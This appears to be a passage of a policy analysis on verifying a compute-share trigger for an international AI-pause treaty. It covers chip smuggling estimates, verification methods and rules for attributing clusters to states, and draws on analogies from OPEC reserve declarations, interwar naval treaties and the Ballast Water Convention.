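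The 5% estimate leaves out chips smuggled past US export controls. Grunewald and Fist, cited by Epoch AI, estimated with significant uncertainty that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024. If all of them were H100s, that one year would add about 13% to China's total of 750,000 (5% of 15 million), though the real addition would be smaller because the A100 is a weaker chip. B needed to hide 18.5%, so an official count that missed smuggled chips could come close to causing a false start even if the holdout's government reported nothing.

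The US government may not have a better number, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers a public count partly in case it lacks a credible one. Figures for American companies can be uncertain too. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026), the range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap twice the size of the estimate for all Chinese companies. The uncertainty is about how Google divides its chips between its own AI lab, cloud customers and other work, so it would affect the trigger only if the treaty attributed compute to its users.

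### Absolute bars

Drafters could replace the share with an absolute bar, for example that the holdouts together hold less than 10 units. The trigger would then not depend on the signatories' compute, so they couldn't start the pause by inventing chips or block it by hiding them. Requiring signatories to hold at least 90 units would instead keep false reports about holdouts from affecting the trigger.

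The table shows roughly how many units would change the result in the same two cases as before. B is the only holdout in the attempts to start the pause early. A, B, C and 37 small states have joined in the attempts to block it.

| Trigger | Hidden outside, to start early | Invented inside, to start early | Added outside, to block | Hidden inside, to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories hold at least 90% | 2.22 | 20 | 4.11 | 37 |
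| Holdouts hold less than 10 units | 2 | No effect | 3.7 | No effect |
| Signatories hold at least 90 units | No effect | 2 | No effect | 3.7 |

Each absolute bar removes two kinds of false report but makes the other two slightly or much easier. Under the limit on holdouts, B has to hide 2 units instead of 2.22, because under a share, hiding chips also shrinks the world total, and a tenth of that total shrinks with it. This small disadvantage is worth accepting because the signatories' figures no longer affect activation. The signatories would still have to declare their chips so that the pause could cover them, but a dispute over A's inventory couldn't delay the start of the pause.

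The minimum for signatories is easier to manipulate. They would have to overstate their total by only 2 units instead of 20, and they might not have to overstate it at all. If A bought 2 more units of chips, the signatories would reach 90 while B stayed outside with no less compute than before.

A limit on the holdouts' compute also better reflects what a state wants to know before it pauses, which is what the holdouts could still train. Ten units can train the same model whether the paused states own 90 units or 900. But the limit goes out of date quickly. If every state doubled its compute between the drafting and the count, D and the 23 small states would hold 12.6 units and the pause couldn't begin, although the covered share would still be 93.7%. The drafters could let the limit rise by a fixed percentage each year, but they would have to forecast chip production. Or they could tie it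 to the measured world total, but then the trigger would again depend on the signatories' figures.

### Oil reserves under a quota

States have changed the figures they report when a rule began to use them. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) restrains production by giving its members quotas, and in the 1980s a member's quota depended partly on its declared reserves, the oil it said it could still extract. In *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005), Ali Hussain, a researcher at OPEC until 1986, calculated that five members declared increases totaling 237 billion barrels between 1984 and 1988.

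The geologist Colin Campbell used old issues of the same magazine to reconstruct the sequence in *Just how much oil does the Middle East really have* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005). His dates differ from Hussain's by up to two years, but both accounts put Kuwait first and Saudi Arabia last.

| Producer | Declared before the jump (billion barrels) | Declared after | Year, according to Campbell |
|---|---|---|---|
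| Kuwait | 64 | 90 | 1985 |
| Abu Dhabi | 31 | 92 | 1988 |
| Iran | 49 | 93 | 1988 |
| Iraq | 47 | 100 | 1988 |
| Saudi Arabia | 170 | 258 | 1990 |

Kuwait had raised its figure again, to 92 billion, in 1987. Abu Dhabi then declared exactly 92 billion and Iran 93 billion. Geologists working independently would be very unlikely to arrive at such close numbers. Campbell also points to the Neutral Zone, an oil-producing area that Kuwait and Saudi Arabia share. Both countries raised their national figures sharply but not the zone's, presumably because they had no common motive to raise it.

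After the jumps, the reported reserves hardly changed. Hussain notes that Kuwait declared reserves of 96.5 billion barrels every year from 1991 to 2002, although it pumped nearly 7.8 billion barrels over that period. The International Energy Agency, which advises oil-importing countries, put OPEC's total reserves at 538 billion barrels in 1985 and 766 billion in 1990. In a passage quoted in *Next intelligence failure* (Mushalik, 2004), the agency attributed the rise to quota negotiations and said it had little to do with new discoveries.

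The rival explanation is that the earlier figures were too low. In *The End of Cheap Oil* (Scientific American, 1998), Campbell himself, writing with Jean Laherrère, accepted that some increase was justified, because the governments had inherited their estimates from private oil companies that had probably been cautious. Estimates of a field's size also tend to rise as engineers learn more about it. *Reserve growth of the world's giant oil fields* (Klett and Schmoker, 2005) tracked 186 giant fields from 1981 to 1996 and found that estimated sizes rose 22% in OPEC countries and 63% elsewhere, where no OPEC quotas applied.

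Field growth probably can't account for the whole jump. The OPEC fields in that sample gained 118 billion barrels in fifteen years, while OPEC's declared reserves rose by 228 billion in five years. The comparison is rough, because field sizes include oil already pumped and the sample leaves out smaller fields. Three-quarters of the growth across the whole sample also occurred between 1986 and 1991, so the field estimates may include some of the governments' revisions.

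Saudi Arabia's figure later received some support. CNN's *Saudi Arabia has always claimed vast oil reserves* (2019) reports that the Saudi government announced that year the results of an audit by the American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton, which put the country's reserves at 268.5 billion barrels, slightly above the 266.3 billion the government had declared. The audit doesn't show what the government knew around 1990, because better extraction methods over the next three decades could have made an inflated figure true. But it weakens the claim that the barrels never existed. The timing of the jumps is therefore good evidence of the motive but much weaker evidence of how large the error was.

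It is also unclear whether the higher reserve figures won countries larger quotas. In October 1986 Kuwait held up an OPEC agreement by demanding 90,000 barrels a day on top of its quota of 900,000, citing its past sacrifices. It got 60,000 for two months, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Iraq won a quota equal to Iran's in 1988, but it had rejected the quota system for the previous two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OPEC Stops Squabbling, Agrees on Oil Price Boost*. That rejection may have influenced the other members more than Iraq's declared reserves did. OPEC's ministers bargained over quotas, and reserves were one argument among several. A compute-share trigger would apply its figures mechanically, so an undetected false figure would be certain to have an effect.

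OPEC members kept adjusting their declared reserves. In October 2010 Iraq raised its figure from 115 to 143 billion barrels, and within days Iran raised its own from 138 to 150 billion (Tippee 2010, *OPEC's reserves reflect politics*). Iraq had no quota at the time, but other members were expected to want it to have one.

OPEC+, which adds Russia and other producers to the group, has since had the outside consultants DeGolyer and MacNaughton assess how much each member could produce, as a basis for future quotas. Iraq claims it can produce 5.2 million barrels a day. The consultants put the figure at 5 million according to *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), and at 4.9 million according to *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026). Iraq's objections led OPEC+ on November 29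 to put off using the assessment, possibly until June 2027. A disagreement of about 5% was enough to cause the delay, and no one had to prove the consultants wrong. If a pause treaty required every signatory to accept the compute figures, any of them could delay the pause in the same way.

The oil case is most relevant to states that gain by overstating their compute. D would be one if it wanted to pass for an indispensable holdout. Signatories would have the same motive if the treaty gave them votes or access to shared AI infrastructure in proportion to their declared compute, so drafters should keep such benefits separate from the figures in the trigger. Membership fees in proportion to compute would instead encourage states to understate it.

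Some of the increase in oil reserves may have come from a change of definition. Campbell suspects that Kuwait switched from reporting the oil it had left to reporting all the oil it had ever found, which would explain why pumping no longer reduced the figure. A compute count could be ambiguous in the same way. Epoch AI's ownership estimate adds up chips sold in recent years, and a state could dispute whether chips that have since failed or gone into storage should count. States could also dispute the conversion to H100-equivalents, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI compare chips by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and using another number format would favour different chips. States would need to agree on one definition for all of them before anyone knows whom it will help.

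### Warship tonnage under a cap

A pause limits what signatories can do with their chips, which gives them a reason to declare fewer. The naval treaties between the world wars gave signatories a similar reason to understate their ships' tonnage. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons each and cruisers to 10,000 (U.S. Naval Institute, 1991), and it set the total tonnage of the largest ships in fixed ratios between the powers. The London treaty of 1930 also limited the total tonnage of cruisers and smaller warships. Both treaties defined a ship's tonnage as its "standard displacement", its weight when ready for sea but without fuel. The London text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, even defined the ton as 2,240 pounds.

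Precise definitions did not prevent false declarations. Japan used up its allowance for cruisers with 8-inch guns when it completed four ships of the Takao class, according to Navypedia, and it then turned to the Mogami class, which carried smaller guns. It declared these ships at 8,500 tons each. Their true design weight was 9,500 tons, and they displaced 11,169 tons on trials, according to Military Wiki. Under a cap on total tonnage, declaring a lower weight left room for more ships.

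The fairest measure of the understatement is the thousand-ton gap between the declared and designed displacement. Displacement measured on trials includes fuel, which the treaty's definition leaves out, and poor design may explain some of the remaining excess, since the finished ships were unstable and their hull welds cracked. Germany understated by more with the battleship Bismarck, which it announced at 35,000 tons and built at about 41,000.

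Germany also had a relative limit. A 1935 agreement with Britain allowed its fleet up to 35% of the Royal Navy's tonnage. The arithmetic resembles that of the compute share, because hiding one ton in the German fleet did as much to satisfy the ratio as inventing 2.9 tons in the British one. But Germany had little need to hide tonnage to meet the ratio at first. *Disarmament in Perspective* (California State College at Los Angeles Foundation, 1968) points out that its fleet was so small that it would take many years of building to reach 35%. Germany instead broke the limit on individual ships, which affected it much sooner.

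Naval Gazing (2019), a blog on naval history, accepts that cheating was extensive but argues that it is unfair to call the treaties ineffective. The 1968 study, which the US arms control agency commissioned, warns that the agreements of the period can supply "historical precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument". The agreements still show that governments understated their figures even for cruisers, which they couldn't hide for long, and chips are much easier to hide.

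The Mogami declaration left out 10.5% of the design weight. If every signatory in the worked example left out the same proportion of its chips, the covered share would fall from 93.7% to 93.0%, and the pause would begin as planned. A alone would then have 7.4 units outside the pause, nearly as much as C's whole stock.

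## Checking declared compute before the trigger is declared met

Before anyone declares the trigger met, a reviewer has to estimate how many AI chips the signatories and the holdouts each hold. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount and location of compute among what outsiders could verify now or soon. By contrast, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, though five years of serious effort might change that.

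Harack and colleagues also distinguish unilateral checks, such as satellite images and espionage, from cooperative ones, which need the help of the state being checked. A reviewer can use both kinds on a signatory but only unilateral checks on a holdout that refuses access.

### Chip sales and customs records

Sales records are the natural place to start, because they already exist and only a few companies design most of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds up deliveries from chip companies' earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage, then divides them among the buyers. The result differs slightly from the number of chips in use, because chip companies often record a sale when the hardware reaches a server assembler, and a cluster may start running only weeks or months after delivery.

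Epoch AI gives a 90% range for many of its estimates, with a 5% chance that the true figure is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. The last two columns show how far each end of the range is from the central figure.

| Estimate, end of 2025 | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own AI chips (TPUs) | About 4 million | 3.1–4.5 million | −22% | +13% |
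| Compute used by SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | −10% | +14% |
| Compute used by OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | −28% | +25% |
| Compute used by Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | −29% | +44% |
| Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | −56% | +142% |

Four of the five rows are for American companies that publish at least some information, and none of those ranges is as narrow as ±5%. The range for a whole country should be narrower, because it doesn't matter which of two American companies has a chip if both count for the United States.

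Sales records also cover holdouts that buy from foreign suppliers, but they miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate smuggling into China. The first took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, and scaled that number up to account for undetected cases. Its central estimate was 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each probably sold, and its central estimate was 700,000. The estimates are fairly close, but the first depends on a detection rate that could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and Epoch AI chose its central value of 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

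The same report implies that China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Even if that figure is exactly right, adding the smuggled chips gives a central total of about 1.9 million and a high end of about 2.8 million, which is 50% higher. The high end also depends on the statistical method, because Epoch AI narrowed the range by blending its two estimates. The grey-market estimate alone has a high end of 2.3 million smuggled H100-equivalents, which would put China's total at 3.5 million.

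Customs records give a partly independent check on declared compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, based on trade records and Chinese production. Comparing two countries' records can also reveal missing shipments. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Part of the gap may be innocent, since customs services sometimes classify the same goods differently.

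The importing country reported the larger figure. If a holdout stopped publishing its import data, a reviewer would see only the exporters' figure, which in this case was less than a sixth as large.

### Power use and satellite images

Analysts can use satellite images to check any country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that large clusters are easy to see from above because they need so much cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts combine the images with building permits and company disclosures. They estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, then work out how many chips that power could run.

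Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this to a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Analysts judged that its buildings were operating because satellite images showed coloured streaks from moving fans, vapour above the cooling towers and, in one case, cars parked outside. They estimated 170 megawatts of power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The images couldn't show which chips were inside, so the analysts relied on company disclosures and on which Huawei chips were available. They also applied a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for server racks in the area. Their estimate for the site nearly doubled between May and August 2026, when another building started up, so a reviewer using three-month-old images would have missed nearly half of it.

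Epoch AI's researchers told TechSpot that capacity estimates based on cooling can vary by up to a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. Converting power to chips can add a similar error. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's fleet needed about 1.1 at the end of 2025, judging by the 1.9 gigawatts it disclosed and Epoch AI's estimate of its compute. The two power figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but mistaking one kind of chip for another could still distort the count. Errors at different sites partly cancel out if they are independent, but not if the analysts have assumed the wrong fan speed everywhere.

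These errors apply only to known sites. TechSpot reports that some data centres don't appear in any news story, rumour or database. Horinger was easy to find because its construction began with an official ceremony, but it has 81,000 H100-equivalents, and *How to Catch a GPU* could not rule out that a determined state could conceal that much compute.

Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's figures for China as a lower bound because the data cover only verified systems. A lower bound is sensible for an economic study, but a trigger also needs an upper bound on the holdouts' compute, because the reviewer may have missed some of their chips.

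### Inspections and insiders' reports

Inspectors at a declared data centre can count the chips directly, so the error there should be small. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, and a perfect count at declared sites doesn't help with it.

The best available figure for audit error comes from proposals for auditing AI companies. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that a robust audit could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland's best guess is that the auditors would have to verify the companies' chip inventory as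 well as how the chips are used.

Nobody has yet tested that figure, and it concerns how a company divides its compute between research, customers and other uses. Counting chips should be easier than classifying how they are used, so 5% is a reasonable assumption for signatories that admit inspectors everywhere. It would be too optimistic for signatories that keep inspectors out of military sites.

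A holdout can refuse inspection. Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear non-proliferation rules, inspectors may presume a violation when a state won't cooperate. A holdout to an AI pause has made no promise, so refusing access doesn't break any rule. Drafters can still let a refusal affect the count, for instance by having the reviewer assume the highest plausible compute figure for that state.

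Insiders may know about sites that satellites have missed. Baker and colleagues consider national intelligence, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. Whistleblower programmes are simple and nearly ready to use, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues think evidence from personnel is too unreliable to support an agreement on its own, though states could start collecting it quickly.

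Insiders' reports also can't be given a percentage error. One engineer can reveal a hidden cluster, but a lack of further reports doesn't show that there are no others. If a holdout state refuses access, interviews there are impossible, which leaves defectors and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues warn that intelligence is harder for third parties to verify.

### Accusations based on secret evidence

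A signatory that wants to block the pause by inflating the estimate for D might say that its evidence is secret. D would then have to prove that something does not exist, an uneven burden of proof that Harack and colleagues list among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements. But a reviewer who ignores all secret intelligence might miss chips that B has hidden from satellites and customs officers.

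Drafters could require evidence that every party can examine. A government could often meet this requirement without revealing its sources, by disclosing a cluster's location so that other states can buy satellite images of it and compare trade records. The states would need an agreed way to interpret the images, which doesn't exist yet. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

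Some accurate intelligence reports would still fail this test, such as a report of an underground site that no outsider can see. This is less of a risk for A than for other states, because the trigger can't be met without A, and A can delay ratifying if it distrusts the figures for B. C has no such protection if it has already ratified, and A would lose its protection once it ratified.

A state making a claim should also have to give a range and explain both ends. "Between one and seven units" is much more informative to the reviewer than "up to seven", and a state that can't defend the low end probably has little evidence.

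Accusers should also face a penalty for false claims, which requires claims that can be tested. Investigators can check whether D has 100,000 H100-equivalents at a particular site or whether a particular shipment arrived, but they can't disprove a claim that D has hidden clusters somewhere. The reviewer could therefore accept only claims that name a place or a shipment, and drop any that nobody has confirmed within sixty days. The deadline is necessary because D may want to look indispensable and so choose not to refute a false claim.

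The penalty for a failed claim could be to pay for the investigation and lose the right to delay the next count. A much heavier penalty would be a mistake, because intelligence offered in good faith is often wrong, and the states with the best spies might keep quiet about B rather than risk being punished.

### Counting signatories low and holdouts high

A reviewer who has a range for each state still has to decide which figure in the range to use. The cautious answer is to take the low end for every signatory and the high end for every holdout, then declare the trigger met only if the covered share still reaches the bar. If s is the possible error for signatories and h the possible error for holdouts, a 90% trigger requires

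P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + N(1 + h)] ≥ 0.9

Suppose s is 5% and h is 20%. If every state except B joins, the reviewer counts the signatories' compute as 83.6 units instead of 88, and B's as 14.4 instead of 12. The signatories' share is then 85.3%, so the pause doesn't begin. If B hides 2.22 units, which would be enough to start the pause under an ordinary count, the reviewer estimates B's stock at 9.78 units and counts it as 11.73. The signatories' share is then 87.7%, which is still too low to start the pause.

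The same treatment does not block a genuine activation. If A, B, C and 37 small states join, they count for 89.0 units and the holdouts for 7.56. The members' share falls from 93.7% to 92.2%, which is still enough to begin the pause.

The rule makes a false start harder but obstruction easier. The table compares it with a count that uses the central estimates. In the first row, B is the only state that has not joined, and in the second, A, B, C and 37 small states have joined.

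| Manipulation | Central estimates | Cautious count |
|---|---|---|
| Units B must hide to start the pause | 2.22 | 4.26 |
| Units someone must add to the estimate of the holdouts to block it | 4.11 | 1.94 |

With cautious counting, B would have to hide about 639,000 H100-equivalents at the January 2026 scale, which would take seven sites of up to 100,000 each instead of four. But someone trying to block the pause could do so by falsely alleging three such sites instead of seven. A treaty that adopts cautious counting therefore needs strict rules on accusations more than other treaties do.

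With these errors, the cautious rule has the same effect as raising the bar to 91.9% and using central estimates. If the error for holdouts rose to 50%, the equivalent bar would be 93.4%. The cautious rule's advantage over a fixed higher bar is that better evidence makes the trigger easier to meet, so a signatory that wanted the pause to start could help by opening its own data centres or sharing its trade records.

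The further the true share is above 90%, the wider the ranges can be without blocking a true activation. Each figure in the table is the largest error for the holdouts that still lets the pause begin.

| Error for signatories | A, B, C and 37 small states join (93.7%) | All except C join (92%) | All except D join (96%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 28% | 167% |
| 5% | 57% | 21% | 153% |
| 10% | 49% | 15% | 140% |
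| 20% | 32% | 2% | 113% |

In the first case, the 50% uncertainty about China's total would be just acceptable if inspectors had measured the signatories' compute to within 5%, but slightly too large if they had measured it only to within 10%. Without inspections, uncertainty about the signatories' own compute could also make the trigger fail. If their figures were as uncertain as the estimate for OpenAI, whose low end is 28% below its central value, the share would be 89.9% even if the error for the holdouts were only 20%.

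In the second case, C could block the pause by making its stock a little harder to estimate, perhaps by no longer publishing customs data. If everyone else joins and the error for C is 20%, the share is 90.1% and the pause begins without C. If the error rises to 22%, the share falls below 90% and the pause does not begin. Drafters could prevent this by capping the error that the reviewer may add for any holdout, though a low cap would sometimes ignore real uncertainty.

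Cautious counting can also be harsher than the evidence justifies. Epoch AI warns that the errors in its estimates may be correlated, because an overestimate of Nvidia's total output raises the figures for many owners at once. An error that raises every state's figure by the same percentage doesn't change the covered share. Yet the cautious rule lowers the signatories' figures and raises the holdouts', as if their errors ran in opposite directions. A better version would simulate all the states together and use the low end of the resulting range for the covered share. That version would be harder to explain to parliaments, and states would have to agree on the model.

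The choice of rule could decide whether the pause can start without China. Under a 90% trigger based on Epoch AI's ownership figures, it would, because those figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If China had 2.8 million of them, and the reviewer reduced everyone else's total by 5%, the share without China would be about 87%. The pause would then need China, without raising the trigger to 95%.

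### The Ballast Water Convention's recount

Ships are much easier to count than chips, because a merchant ship normally has one flag and governments keep ship registers. Still, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, took two months to determine whether one of its treaties had met its trigger.

The Ballast Water Convention aims to stop ships from spreading invasive species in the water they carry for balance. Under Article 18, it takes effect twelve months after at least 30 states with at least 35% of the world's merchant tonnage have joined. By November 2015, enough states had joined, but their combined tonnage was too low. Morocco's ratification on November 23 brought the share to 32.93%, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ballast Water Management Convention So Close* (2015), and Indonesia ratified the next day.

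The IMO's Secretary-General, Koji Sekimizu, then announced that the convention might have reached the required tonnage, according to ABS, which sets technical standards for ships. An IMO spokesperson told Seatrade Maritime that the result of a check on Indonesia's fleet would come later that week. Seatrade Cruise was already reporting that the convention looked set to take effect in late November 2016.

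The available figures disagreed. Data from 2014 put the share at 34.07%, including Indonesia, Morocco and Ghana, which all ratified in November. Newer figures, released on December 16, suggested that the convention had narrowly passed 35%. According to IMO's *Entry into force still unconfirmed* (2015), the IMO didn't rely on the newer figures because it had compiled them to work out its members' fees, partly from tonnages that the members supplied, and the deadlines sometimes left no time for verification. Some parties had also gained ships and others had lost them since June. Sekimizu ordered a full check of what the tonnage had been when the three states ratified.

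In January 2016, IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* reported that the 47 states had at most 34.56% of the world's tonnage. The data company doing the recount, IHS Maritime & Trade, needed up to three more weeks to finish, but an upper limit below 35% already showed that the trigger had not been met. The reviewer of an AI pause could likewise stop early, once the highest plausible count fell below the threshold or the lowest exceeded it.

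IMO announced that Belgium joined soon afterwards, bringing the share to 34.82%. Finland had been expected to join in the same week as Indonesia but joined only in September 2016, raising the share to 35.14%. The convention took effect on September 8, 2017. Seatrade Maritime's *Panama ratifies IMO ballast water convention* reported that Panama, which had the world's largest fleet, joined a month after Finland and raised the share to 53.28%.

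An error of only about 2% in the signatories' tonnage would have turned 34.56% into 35%. No current method could measure AI chips accurately enough to settle a result that close. Panama's accession shows that supporters of a pause would do better to recruit another large state than to dispute small differences in the share. If D joined A, B, C and the 37 small states, the share would rise to 97.7%. Even with a 5% error in the signatories' figure, the remaining holdouts could then have four times their estimated compute without changing the result.

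If the recount had found enough tonnage, the convention would have taken effect on November 24, 2016, twelve months after Indonesia's ratification, however long the checking took. That was acceptable because shipowners had a year to prepare. But if a pause began immediately and the reviewer backdated it, states could learn that they had been breaking it for two months without knowing. A pause treaty should count each state's chips on the day of the last ratification needed, but impose obligations only after the reviewer has announced the result.

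A recount also needs a deadline. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate it grows by more than a fifth in two months, so even an accurate recount would soon be out of date. A state that wanted delay could also demand repeated recounts. Drafters could allow only one recount, limited to thirty days, after which the reviewer would have to decide on the available evidence.

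### Correcting a wrong finding

The IMO's mistaken hint in November 2015 did little damage, because nobody would have had to comply for another year. In an AI pause, A might stop its training runs on the day of activation, and it could not recover the lost months even if the mistake were later corrected. A gap of thirty or sixty days between the announcement and the start would allow time for challenges, but developers would rush to finish training runs before the deadline.

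General treaty law would probably not help a state that discovered the error later. The Vienna Convention lets a state escape a treaty because of error or fraud, but those rules concern why it joined the treaty. A miscount of B's chips would come years after the state agreed, and B may not have taken part in the negotiations. The pause treaty therefore needs its own clause saying who can reopen the finding, on what evidence, and what then happens to the obligations.

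Any signatory that regretted joining could use that clause to escape the pause, so cancelling the pause should be harder than blocking it. One way is to require a cautious count to start the pause but use central estimates to cancel it. After A, B, C and 37 small states had activated the pause, a state that wanted to cancel it would have to add 4.11 units to the estimate of the holdouts' compute, compared with 1.94 to block it before activation.

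This version would still catch B. Suppose B hid 4.26 units and the pause began without B. Once investigators had found just over 2.04 of those units, the central estimate of the covered share would fall below 90% and the finding would fail. The test should count the chips each state had on the original counting date, so that anything B built later wouldn't reopen the question.

The signatories could then give B thirty days to join and release everyone immediately if B refused. Without such a provision, A might have to give the twelve months' notice required by MIRI's draft.

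B would keep whatever it had gained in the meantime. Being caught may not deter B, because it loses nothing when a pause it never joined collapses. Signatories that make chips or chipmaking equipment could agree in advance to restrict sales to any holdout whose hidden compute caused a false start, so that holdouts would at least have something to lose.

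## Deciding which country a cluster counts for

A state can change the count without reporting any false figures by moving a cluster across a border, selling it or renting it out before the counting date.

Transferring chips can also shift the covered share much more than hiding them. Suppose A, B, C and 37 small states have joined, the bar is 90%, and a signatory wants to prevent activation. Hiding signatories' chips would take 37 units, while transferring chips to a holdout would take just over 3.7. Each transferred unit leaves P and also enters N, where it takes nine more units in P to offset it. One transferred unit therefore has the same effect as ten hidden ones, or 1/(1 − T) hidden ones for any bar T.

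In the opposite case, every state except B has joined, and B wants to start the pause without joining it. B has to transfer 2 of its 12 units to signatories, slightly fewer than the 2.22 it would have to hide. If B gives those chips up, it hasn't cheated anyone, since the treaty allowed the holdouts 10 units and they now have 10. But B might keep using the chips, or arrange to get them back later. The attribution rule determines whether such a transfer changes the count.

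### Location, owner or user

A location rule counts a cluster for the state where it is located. An owner rule counts it for the home state of the company that owns the chips. A user rule counts it for the home state of whoever runs models on it. A data centre in the United Arab Emirates that an American company owns and a Chinese developer rents would therefore count for the Emirates under a location rule, the United States under an owner rule, and China under a user rule.

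| Rule | The cluster counts for | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Location | United Arab Emirates | Shipping the chips to another country |
| Owner | United States | Selling the chips, or moving the company's headquarters |
| User | China | Ending the lease, or signing it through a foreign subsidiary |

If the US and the Emirates have joined and China hasn't, this cluster adds to P under the location and owner rules and to N under the user rule.

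*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that several governments may have a claim to the same data centre under international law, because a state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and also over its own companies abroad. The paper adds that a claim does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement power and the company's cooperation. The host country has the most direct control, because it can cut off the electricity or send in the police.

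Baker and colleagues want commitments from every state that hosts large-scale AI compute, since a host could misuse the chips itself or rent them to a party to the agreement. This favours counting a cluster for the country where it is located. A location rule is also easier for a reviewer to check, because satellites can show where a data centre is but not who owns or rents the chips inside.

The user rule comes closest to what rival states worry about, but it is the hardest to apply. A lease can begin or end without any visible change at the site, and a cluster may have several users. In its list of AI clusters, Epoch AI describes a planned site in Texas whose builder was expected to lease it to Oracle, which would lease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. All of these companies are American, but in a similar chain across borders, each company could be from a different country.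 Baker and colleagues point out the same difficulty in assigning blame when someone breaks the rules on a rented cluster, since an inspector has to decide whether the cloud provider or its customer is responsible. They suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, because these would probably notice them before an international inspector did.

An owner rule can also be misleading. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The owner rule would count those chips for Singapore. But Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and Grunewald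 writes that it looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. An owner rule therefore has to account for parent companies and large lenders as well as the registered owner.

In the worked example so far, each cluster's host, owner and user have come from the same state. Suppose instead that 3 of the 4 units in D belong to a company from A, which rents them to developers from B.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Covered share if only C and D stay out |
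|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 70 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 88% |
| Owner | 73 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 91% |
| User | 70 | 15 | 8 | 1 | 91% |

Together, C and D can block the pause under the location rule but not under the other two. However, the three units are in D whichever rule is used, so D's government could take them over on the day the pause began.

American export law now applies all three tests at once. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for buyers that have an American parent. The responsible agency, BIS (2026), said the aim was to stop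 companies from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. An export rule can combine tests because failing any one of them is a reason to require a licence. Combining them is harder when calculating a covered share, because every chip must be counted in either P or N.

### How China's share changes with the measure

Epoch AI has published several estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute. For each one, the last column shows the covered share if the treaty used that estimate and every state except China joined.

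| What the estimate counts | Period | China's share | Covered share without China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location | May 2025 | 15% | 85% |
| Computing power, from trade records and Chinese production | Since 2022, published October 2026 | About 10% | About 90% |
| Number of chips, from the same trade-based analysis | Same | About 18% | About 82% |
| Computing power that Chinese companies own | End of 2025 | Just over 5% | Just under 95% |

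Without China, a 90% trigger would be met under the ownership estimate but not under the location estimate. Under the trade estimate, the result would depend on rounding. An 80% trigger would be met without China under all four measures, while a 95% trigger would narrowly fail even under the ownership estimate.

The measure also matters if the two leading powers go first, because it changes their combined share. On the location figures, the United States has about three-quarters of cluster performance, and it and China together would reach about 90%. On the trade figures, Epoch AI gives the United States 72%, and the two reach only 82%. The ownership figures are less complete. Epoch AI attributes over 70% of the world's compute to five American companies. Adding China's share brings the total to at least 75%, and including other American companies would raise it further.

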